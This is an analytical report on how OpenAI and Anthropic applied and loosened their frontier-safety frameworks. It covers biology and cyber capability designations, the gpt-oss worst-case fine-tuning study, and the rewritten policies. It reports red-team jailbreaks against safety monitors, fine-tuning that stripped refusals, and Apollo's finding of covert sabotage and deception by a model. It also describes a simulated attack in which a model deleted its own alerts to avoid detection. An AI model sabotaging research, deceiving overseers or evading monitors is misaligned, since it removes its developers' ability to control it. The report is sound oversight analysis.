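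OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the unprotected agent. They rated its biological advice as close to a specialist's and expected it to help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience most. They thought an undergraduate with some biology, who counts as a novice under OpenAI's definition, would still need practical skills and judgement, so the agent might not be enough for the people the threshold covers. The agent also made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months. The experts still worried about a resourceful novice who persisted.

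OpenAI based its decision mainly on the trend across its models. It described its previous models as already on the cusp of High, and argued that each recent improvement "may appear minor" on its own but that several together could take a model across the threshold. The O-ring reviewers had done the opposite when they accepted new damage because it resembled the old. OpenAI's reasoning is the best evidence against drift in this episode, because drift happens when small changes are accepted one at a time. But it also raises the question of why OpenAI had not designated o3 as High. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, found that the agent scored about the same as o3 on OpenAI's tests. He agreed that the agent might be dangerous, but thought that OpenAI had not ruled this out for its earlier models either.

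### Trials with novices

Anthropic had given one group of participants an unprotected Claude to measure how much it could help. OpenAI's published trials with novices instead tested whether the agent was still useful to an attacker with its protections on. OpenAI first tried out the method on experienced testers without a background in biosafety, then hired contractors trained in science or engineering but not in biology.

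Each participant spent at least a day getting to know the agent and then took two one-hour quizzes. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing either anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. Participants could use search engines for one quiz and ChatGPT agent for the other. On abrin, the 38 people without the agent averaged 44.7 percent and the 48 with it averaged 50.5 percent. On anthrax, the 48 without it averaged 37.8 percent and the 33 with it averaged 36.9 percent.

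OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It tested whether the agent's benefit exceeded that size and got p-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values this close to 1 suggest that any benefit was smaller, so OpenAI's conclusion that the agent "did not have a large effect" is fair. A moderate effect remains possible, especially for abrin, where the group with the agent did almost six points better. An hour is also very short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI expected a real attacker would need to question the model. OpenAI called the trials an imperfect proxy for real conditions.

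Because these participants used the protected agent, their results could not show whether the unprotected one had crossed the threshold. OpenAI relied on question sets and experts' opinions to judge that. It had said in June that it was investing in laboratory studies with novices, but it did not wait for them before adding protections.

### The protections and the people who attacked them

OpenAI considered novices the main danger, but on the advice of experts it also prepared for the agent helping specialists create or modify known threats. The High threshold does not cover this second danger, so preparing for it went beyond what OpenAI's framework required.

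OpenAI divided biological requests into three categories: help with weapons that has no likely legitimate use, detailed help that could serve either research or an attack, and general science. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse requests in the first category and to withhold actionable detail in the second. Against difficult prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the training alone produced a safe answer 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 77.9 percent for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not consider High capability.

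Two automated monitors back up the agent's training by checking all of its traffic, including users' messages, its use of outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier picks out biological content, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether it is safe to show the user. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught 96 percent of biological content. The reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous material in a set of deliberately hard examples, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless.

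OpenAI also scans conversations for people who seem to be trying to make a biological weapon, and bans them. In extreme cases it may notify the police. It tested the system on two days of traffic from its own testers. The system flagged every active tester for human review, and staff then banned the accounts.

Outside testers found more weaknesses than OpenAI's own figures suggest. The UK government's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI patched all of them. OpenAI gave the institute an advantage over real attackers by showing it the monitors' reasoning and the policy text. Sixteen testers with biosafety-related doctorates made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed each of these before launch or decided on review that the content was permissible. FAR.AI, a safety research organization,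 spent 40 hours testing and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the protections depended heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure, but judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

OpenAI published one paragraph on security. It listed access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and dedicated security teams, but did not state that these met the framework's High standard. That standard includes regular third-party audits and approval by several people for changes to critical systems. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the security requirements, which are half of its duties for a High model.

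### Praise and doubts

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, published Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence, and for publishing a detailed account and inviting outside testers. She still wanted to know how well the protections would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet the researchers it planned to give a less restricted version, and how quickly it could stop an attacker.

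*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without the safeguards.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's case for release depended for the first time on showing that its safeguards worked. Until then, OpenAI could argue that its models were too weak to do severe harm, as it still did in April 2025. He considered the safeguards moderately robust but was otherwise unsure. He doubted that OpenAI could keep users from persistently jailbreaking the agent, and he expected banned users to open new accounts. Since OpenAI had patched the known attacks, nobody could tell how hard it would be to find new ones. He still ranked this work with Anthropic's and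 Google DeepMind's, and above that of all other developers.

His concern about bans is reasonable, but OpenAI had anticipated it and taken measures against people who return under new accounts. His concern about patches is harder to answer, because fixing seven attacks shows only that those seven no longer work. A better measure would be how many hours a skilled tester needs to find a new one, and OpenAI did not publish that figure for the finished product.

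### GPT-5 and the weight of the biology designation

Three weeks later OpenAI also designated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability. GPT-5 used a fast model for most questions and this slower one for difficult ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company still had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI also began training its models to give as much help with doubtful requests as the safety rules allow, rather than either complying or refusing. In biology, this can mean a general answer without the details. OpenAI reported that the change made GPT-5 both safer and more helpful on requests that could have legitimate or dangerous uses.

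The biology designation does well on the five questions. No accident prompted it, and OpenAI had said a month earlier that it expected this step. Anthropic's decision in May may have added some pressure, since OpenAI would have looked worse by comparison if it had done nothing. No rule required OpenAI to act on inconclusive results, so it chose to be cautious. That reflects better on its judgement than on its framework, which leaves it free to decide the other way next time.

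The designation required engineering work from OpenAI and led to some wrongly blocked answers, but there is no sign that it delayed the launch. Outsiders could examine the protections against misuse but not the security, and a British government institute repeatedly broke the misuse protections before release. OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology in February 2026. Leaving security aside, a steady developer seems perhaps a few times more likely than a drifting one to do all this, which makes this evidence about as strong as that from Anthropic's deployment protections.

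### GPT-5.3-Codex and the cybersecurity threshold

A model reaches the High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it found that the model was below the threshold and expected others to cross it soon. OpenAI also said it was planning as though each new model could reach High.

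OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that they all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to cause wide damage or avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes one benchmark for each skill, with a pass mark that serves as a warning signal. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High designation, because the tests were simpler than real attacks.

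GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. It only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional hacking puzzles, and scored 90 percent to its predecessor's 87 on a benchmark of flaws in web applications. It improved more in simulated networks, where it completed 80 percent of the scenarios, up from 53 percent. OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out High capability. Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, found that it solved none of the challenges in a harder benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as a conservative posture that warning signals can trigger. The label was again a precaution, and on this evidence a fairly generous one.

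### Looser protections than in biology

The protections followed the same plan as those for ChatGPT agent, with safety training, two layers of monitors and account penalties. OpenAI applied them less strictly because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Any logged-in user could use the advanced abilities by default, but heavy users had to verify their identity. OpenAI also told users in *Cyber Safety* that the monitors would redirect high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

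Testers broke these protections more easily. In one campaign, they spent 1,375 hours attacking the reasoning monitor and found six complete universal jailbreaks, or roughly one every 230 hours. In another campaign, testers reported 132 confirmed cases that the monitor should have blocked but did not. The UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on 77.8 percent of a set of forbidden requests when the attacker could try each one up to 200 times.

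In July 2025 OpenAI patched the universal attacks that the institute found before launch. In February 2026 it decided to launch first and fix the six jailbreaks afterwards. OpenAI argued that the monitor was only one of several layers of protection, and that testers had attacked it with earlier models. It also relied on being able to detect and ban people who got through. Those are fair points, and a cyberattack is usually easier to recover from than an epidemic. But biology and cybersecurity share the "High" label, and if OpenAI launches with known jailbreaks that it would have fixed before launch seven months earlier, the meaning of that label has changed.

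### The complaint

Besides security controls and safeguards against misuse, the framework requires OpenAI to have protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity. Misalignment here means that the model itself causes harm against its developers' wishes, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The requirement covers use inside the company because a model that is good at hacking could get around the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor its models.

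Within days of the launch, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, claimed that OpenAI had not put these protections in place and had broken both the law and its own policy. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January, requires large developers to follow their frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's view of the case, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law mostly requires companies to follow plans they write themselves.

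OpenAI replied that the protections were only necessary for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a major cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI had made the same point in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the protections applied to any model rated High in cybersecurity. It said it would clarify its intention in later versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

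Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

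### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's interpretation has some support in the framework's table, which lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. According to the risk column, a model able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. If the safeguard exists to address that risk, it makes sense for it to depend on autonomy too. But the safeguard column has its own condition, large-scale internal deployment, and does not mention autonomy.

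An appendix to the framework makes the critics' reading more convincing. It lists five claims OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. One is that the model lacks the autonomy to cause the harm, with evaluations of long-range autonomy as the supporting evidence. So the framework treats a lack of autonomy as one way to fulfill the duty, and OpenAI has to demonstrate it. OpenAI, however, reads the duty as arising only once there is evidence of autonomy.

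OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The other evidence in the card was mixed. Irregular's results suggest that the model was weak at planning over long periods. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI interpreted the simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model found a key in a log file and used it to delete the alerts its attack had triggered. The task included avoiding detection, so the model was not disobeying, but the misalignment safeguards are supposed to contain this kind of skill.

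Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that when instructed to sabotage AI research in a simple simulated setting, the model did so better than earlier models and human practitioners. Its rate of covert deception was low but not zero. Apollo warned that the new abilities could weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to cause harm.

OpenAI thus applied two standards of proof in the same document. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated the misalignment safeguards as unnecessary because it did not yet have evidence of long-range autonomy. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, the safeguards would have applied even on its own reading.

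OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, though only after the fact, and it believed the results suggested a low tendency towards misalignment. But it acknowledged that monitoring after the fact could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report for internal use.

The duties that came with each designation, and what OpenAI showed for them, compare as follows:

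| Duty for a High model | ChatGPT agent (biology) | GPT-5.3-Codex (cybersecurity) |
|---|---|---|
| Protections against misuse | Documented; OpenAI patched the universal attacks that the UK institute found | Documented; OpenAI launched before fixing six known jailbreaks of the monitor |
| High-standard security | One general paragraph | Nearly the same paragraph |
| Protections against misalignment in large-scale internal use | Not listed for biology | Listed; OpenAI held that it did not apply |

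The security paragraph in the GPT-5.3-Codex card still referred to the weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", so OpenAI had apparently copied it from the earlier card. The controls may well have improved in the meantime, but readers had no new information to judge them by.

### The weight of the cybersecurity designation

As it had in biology, OpenAI acted on test results before anyone had shown that the model caused serious harm, which counts in its favour. The model passed all three benchmarks, but that did not oblige OpenAI to designate it as High, so the company again chose the more cautious label. But it then used its discretion to choose the lighter reading of the duties that label carried. Anthropic did something similar when it changed its insider rule eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. In both cases the company settled what a demanding rule meant just as the rule was about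 to apply. Vaughan's account of Challenger would lead us to expect this pattern in a drifting organization, although OpenAI, unlike Marshall's managers, announced its interpretation publicly.

The designation placed only a modest burden on OpenAI, which released the model with its advanced abilities available to logged-in users and expected its monitors to affect very little traffic. Proper misalignment safeguards would probably have been more of a burden, because they would have restricted how OpenAI's own engineers used the model in their daily work. OpenAI left out the part of the standard that would have slowed it down the most, and both Rasmussen and Reason would look for drift there.

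Outsiders could check more than usual. The Midas Project found the gap by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published, and under California's law, the complaint could have consequences. But no independent body could settle the disagreement before the model shipped. The designation is weak evidence against drift, because a drifting company could have applied the label too if it could decide afterwards what the label required.

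OpenAI kept the High label, and in September 2026 it designated a later model Critical, the level above High. The disagreement about the safeguard also continued. Fortune (2026) reported in July that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment in large-scale internal use, this time after its models had gone rogue.

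## OpenAI delays its open-weight model for more tests, summer 2025

While OpenAI was building monitors for ChatGPT agent, it was also preparing to publish the weights of another model, which anyone could download and run without monitors. It postponed the release twice, the second time for safety tests. It released the model on 5 August 2025, after concluding that even a well-funded attacker could not raise it to High capability.

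### Two postponements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan to release an open-weight model on 31 March 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as an apparent about-face, because OpenAI had not released an open model since GPT-2 in 2019. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, explained that startups and developers wanted to adapt models to their own tasks and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI also promised to test the model internally and with outside experts (Borgmann, *OpenAI Announces Open-Weight Model with Reasoning*), so safety testing was part of the plan from the start.

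OpenAI originally planned to release the model before the end of June (The Decoder, *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*). On 10 June Altman moved the date to later in the summer because, he wrote, the research team "did something unexpected and quite amazing" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI is delaying its next model*, 2025). He did not say what it was or mention safety.

On 11 July, Altman again postponed the launch, which was due the following week, and gave no new date. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his statement that OpenAI needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led the research, added that "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025), meaning that OpenAI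 could not retire the model as it retires old versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI released the larger gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b about three weeks after the planned date.

### A model without outer protections

The monitors, bans and patches that protect ChatGPT agent don't work for a model running on somebody else's computer, so the model has only the safety training that OpenAI gave it.

Attackers can remove that training too. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the study that OpenAI published with the release. They trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

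Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is one protection that lasts after a model is downloaded. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biosecurity content and roughly halved several biology datasets. But when Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without the halving, the two did about equally well on biology. They thought an attacker might therefore gain little by restoring the biology data, though they could not rule out that it would help.

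OpenAI had no safeguards that would reliably keep working after someone downloaded a model rated High, so a High rating would in practice have ruled out publishing the weights. The safety case therefore depended entirely on showing that the model would stay below High even after an attacker had improved it.

### Playing the attacker

Wallace and colleagues used a method they call malicious fine-tuning to try to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b that a capable attacker could make. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match.

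The study covered biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement because the model was far from High in that area and extra training was unlikely to close the gap. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared the model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. For biology, they also compared it with three open models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

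They trained the biology version to use a web browser and to find errors in laboratory protocols, the skill in which it was furthest behind human experts. It compared with the others as follows:

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against the open models | Against experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of making a weapon | Worse | About equal | Above their mark of 20 percent |
| Practical know-how that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th percentile (63 percent), below the consensus score (80 percent) |
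| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Below the median of 42 percent |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Better than all three | Below the 80th percentile of 36.4 percent |

SecureBio, which had also tested ChatGPT agent, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek with a browser.

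Fine-tuning achieved much less in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, but it scored three points below o3 on professional-level ones. Neither model completed an attack unaided in any of five simulated networks. The fine-tuned model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early. More attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 to reach 75 percent on the professional-level puzzles.

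According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open models.

The first conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly as good at biology as o3, one of the models that OpenAI had placed on the cusp of High. In July OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution, but in August it did not do the same for gpt-oss, which it could never recall after release. That decision has a reasonable defence, since SecureBio had found that the agent was an advance over o3, and nobody found a comparable advance in gpt-oss. Still, a mistake would have been harder to correct with the open model, which is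 a reason to require stronger evidence that it was safe.

The second conclusion depends on which other open models are available, and that changed during the assessment. SecureBio had compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek and found it generally stronger. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking then came out while OpenAI was still working on its assessment, and OpenAI cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would add little. The comparison makes some sense, because an attacker could simply use Kimi K2. It may have overstated the added risk, since nobody had fine-tuned the rival models for harm. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and recommended also considering the absolute risk, so that open models would not reach High through a series of small steps.

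### What the reviewers asked for

OpenAI had the method reviewed externally by METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. It gave them an early draft of the study, details of the training data and an hour to question its authors. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

The most important recommendations concerned the test on errors in published protocols. METR (2025) explained that this was the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline, so it seemed especially important to whether OpenAI would rate a model High. METR asked OpenAI to train the model on similar material, and OpenAI did so by having o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet. OpenAI also fixed a version of the test that had overestimated performance, and added the test on unpublished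 protocols.

OpenAI rejected an urgent recommendation to stop using the published-protocol test in its threshold decisions. The argument for dropping the test was that it imperfectly covers the difficulties of real laboratory work. OpenAI replied that no other test measured the same thing. That is a fair answer, but OpenAI also kept a test that the model failed, and failing it allowed the release. This is less worrying because the model also fell short on the new test, which uses unpublished protocols.

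METR also asked what score would lead OpenAI to classify a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it decides holistically, then that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It disclosed neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of METR's six urgent recommendations and only partly addressed this one.

The review also had narrow terms. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review its account before publication. METR reported that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published study that concerned METR's request for clear thresholds.

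### Whether the test could have failed

A delay that ends in clearance can mean that the company was ready to cancel the release, or that it wanted a document to support a decision it had already made. The best evidence that OpenAI was ready to cancel would be a failing score that it set beforehand and showed to somebody outside. OpenAI says it set such scores, but METR never saw them. OpenAI did make the tests harder where the model was most likely to cross the line. On METR's advice, it gave the model extra training in its weakest dangerous skill, and the model still fell short of the line. A company that only wanted reassurance could have skipped that training, so it is some evidence that OpenAI was ready to cancel.

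The timing is harder to interpret. SecureBio finished its tests before Kimi K2 came out, and Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* puts Kimi K2's launch in the week of the postponement. So some of the worst-case testing was apparently complete when Altman announced that OpenAI needed more. But the delay lasted 16 working days, which would have been just long enough for changes with a 14-day limit. OpenAI has not published the dates of the review, but it certainly did some work after the postponement, because it had to add the newer Chinese models to its comparisons.

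OpenAI's study, in which it made its own model more dangerous, is stronger evidence against drift than the delay. A company whose safety standards were drifting could easily have postponed a launch by three weeks, but it would have had less reason to spend money on such a study. Earlier developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI chose a method that was more likely to produce unfavorable results, published it and let critics examine it.

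### Whether the product was simply late

The model may also have been unfinished. The June delay had nothing to do with safety, and according to ActuIA, Clark explained in July that OpenAI needed more time to release a model it could be proud of. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, saw the second delay as a sign that OpenAI found it hard to keep pace with Chinese open models. Kimi K2 appeared the same week, so an underwhelming release would have been embarrassing, and OpenAI would have looked better citing safety than quality as the reason for the delay.

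Clark called the model's abilities "phenomenal", which suggests that OpenAI was not waiting for better performance, though companies usually praise their unreleased products. Wallace and colleagues tested a "near-final" version, so some training probably continued after their tests, but they reported that the final model had similar abilities. Nothing public rules out that OpenAI used the delay both to run more tests and to improve the model.

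Whatever its reason for the three-week delay, OpenAI lost little direct revenue by waiting, because it was giving the model away.

### After the release

OpenAI claimed in its announcement that gpt-oss offered developers the same safety standards as its recent proprietary models. Its own test results mostly support this. The two gpt-oss models were about as good as o4-mini at refusing prohibited requests and resisting known jailbreaks, but worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The larger model kept those instructions secret in 83 percent of tests, compared with 99 percent for o4-mini. It resisted attempts to hijack it in 78 percent of tests, compared with 92 percent for o4-mini and 64 percent for the smaller model. This weakness matters more for an open model, because developers may rely on such instructions to add safeguards that OpenAI can't provide.

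Most of the information that has come out since concerns the tests. METR published its account of the undisclosed thresholds in October 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR later accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It is much harder to find out how people have used the models, because OpenAI can't monitor downloaded copies.

OpenAI released two more open-weight models that autumn, called gpt-oss-safeguard. TechInformed reported that they classify text according to a safety policy that the developer writes. According to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, they are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss under the same licence. Their release is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would repeat its worst-case tests, because an attacker could already download the models they came from.

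A stronger general-purpose open model would be the real test, but none of the nine releases OpenAI listed between July and early November 2026 was one. Wallace and colleagues expected that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. They wrote that developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing models safely, such as ways to prevent users from training a model for particular tasks.

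## Standards the same companies loosened in 2025 and 2026

While OpenAI and Anthropic were adding protections to their models, both rewrote the policies that determined when those protections were required. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months before it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and gave up its general promise to stop training when safeguards were not ready. Both companies tightened some rules, but they mostly weakened the ones that could have stopped them from building or releasing a model.

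### What OpenAI took out of its framework

The first version of OpenAI's framework had also tracked persuasion, nuclear and radiological weapons, and model autonomy. The second version tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable and severe, if AI would add something that existing tools could not, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

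Persuasion did not meet the criteria. OpenAI now handles it through usage rules, such as restrictions on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations. Fortune (2025) described this as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration. Leaving persuasion out makes sense in a framework about mass casualties, but the last criterion made its exclusion almost certain, because political manipulation causes harm slowly.

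OpenAI made nuclear and radiological weapons and two forms of autonomy Research Categories, which it promises to study but sets no thresholds for. It argued that it could not fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and that its account of how autonomy could cause severe harm was not mature enough. An awkward effect of the measurability criterion is that a danger OpenAI cannot yet measure triggers no protections of its own. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was partly about one such danger, long-range autonomy.

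OpenAI also tightened some rules. It made AI self-improvement a separate category, promised reports on how well its safeguards work, and committed to start building safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. It followed this last rule in its work on biology that summer.

The changes to testing are harder to judge. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. Under the new framework, every covered model gets automated tests, and OpenAI adds deeper studies when its Safety Advisory Group asks for them. A model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. OpenAI said it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. Automated tests may well be good enough, but OpenAI is still fitting its protection to the pace of production, as Reason would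 have predicted.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics objected, and summarized this briefly, the policy does sound like permission to join a race to the bottom.

Under the framework, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has done this. It may then lower its safeguards in that area only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

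OpenAI would break its own policy if it used the clause without announcing it. The other conditions are weaker than they look. Once a rival has released a dangerous model without protections, attackers can use that model, so a second poorly protected one may add little risk. A single weak filter would also make OpenAI's model better protected than the rival's. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

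Under another provision, which has no such conditions, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, and how well those companies protect them, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient for a release. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause. OpenAI had already used a similar argument for gpt-oss, pointing out that Chinese open models were about as capable, although it had also found gpt-oss to be below High.

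### Anthropic's pledge to pause, before and after

Anthropic's old pledge was also conditional. Under a footnote in the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards only if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more careful than the rival.

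Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made the rivals part of the main rule. The two versions compare as follows:

| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security is not ready for a model in training | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
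| Anthropic already has a model that it cannot protect adequately, even with interim measures | Withdraw it from use, or delete its weights | No equivalent rule |
| A model could dramatically speed up AI research | Security against theft by states, at a minimum | Similar security is a recommendation to the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| The evidence is unclear | Act as though the model has crossed the threshold | Delay only on "clear evidence" or "strong evidence" about competitors |

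Both scenarios concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that could achieve in one year what took two years at the average pace of AI progress from 2018 to 2024. In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same strong argument about its own risk, and it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.

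The most worrying situation lies between the two. If Anthropic is level with a rival whose protections are poor, or whose protections it cannot judge, it has no duty to wait. Anthropic wrote that in many cases it would not have enough information to know whether a scenario applied, and version 3.0 lets it continue when it is unsure.

Anthropic also dropped some smaller commitments. In the new version, it no longer promises to run exercises to prepare for incidents, including a pause in training. The weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, a change Anthropic did not explain in its announcement. But it did promise to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the models that need them, whatever its competitors do.

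### Roadmaps and Risk Reports

Anthropic replaced some of the old obligations with two kinds of public document. One of them, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to get better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty combined. Another is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It will also try not to lower a goal just because it missed it.

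On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of its roadmap goals. It had launched its research projects on ambitious forms of security and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It achieved both within about six weeks, and neither required it to give up anything it wanted. The harder goals will show whether a roadmap can push a company to do something it would otherwise put off.

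Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. It must estimate the risk that remains after its protections and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds in its recommendations to the industry, and whether its protections meet those recommendations. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, must approve the report.

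The Risk Reports improve disclosure. The old policy called for summaries of Anthropic's tests and safeguards when it released a model, but did not require an overall estimate of risk. Version 3.0 also provides for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticism, but Anthropic is required to use them only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required outside review, though it was already running trials. A Risk Report can show that Anthropic falls short of its own recommendations without obliging it to stop.

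### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic counted the progress on ASL-3 protections and other companies' adoption of similar frameworks as successes of the old policy. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would convince governments and rivals to act, but this had not happened.

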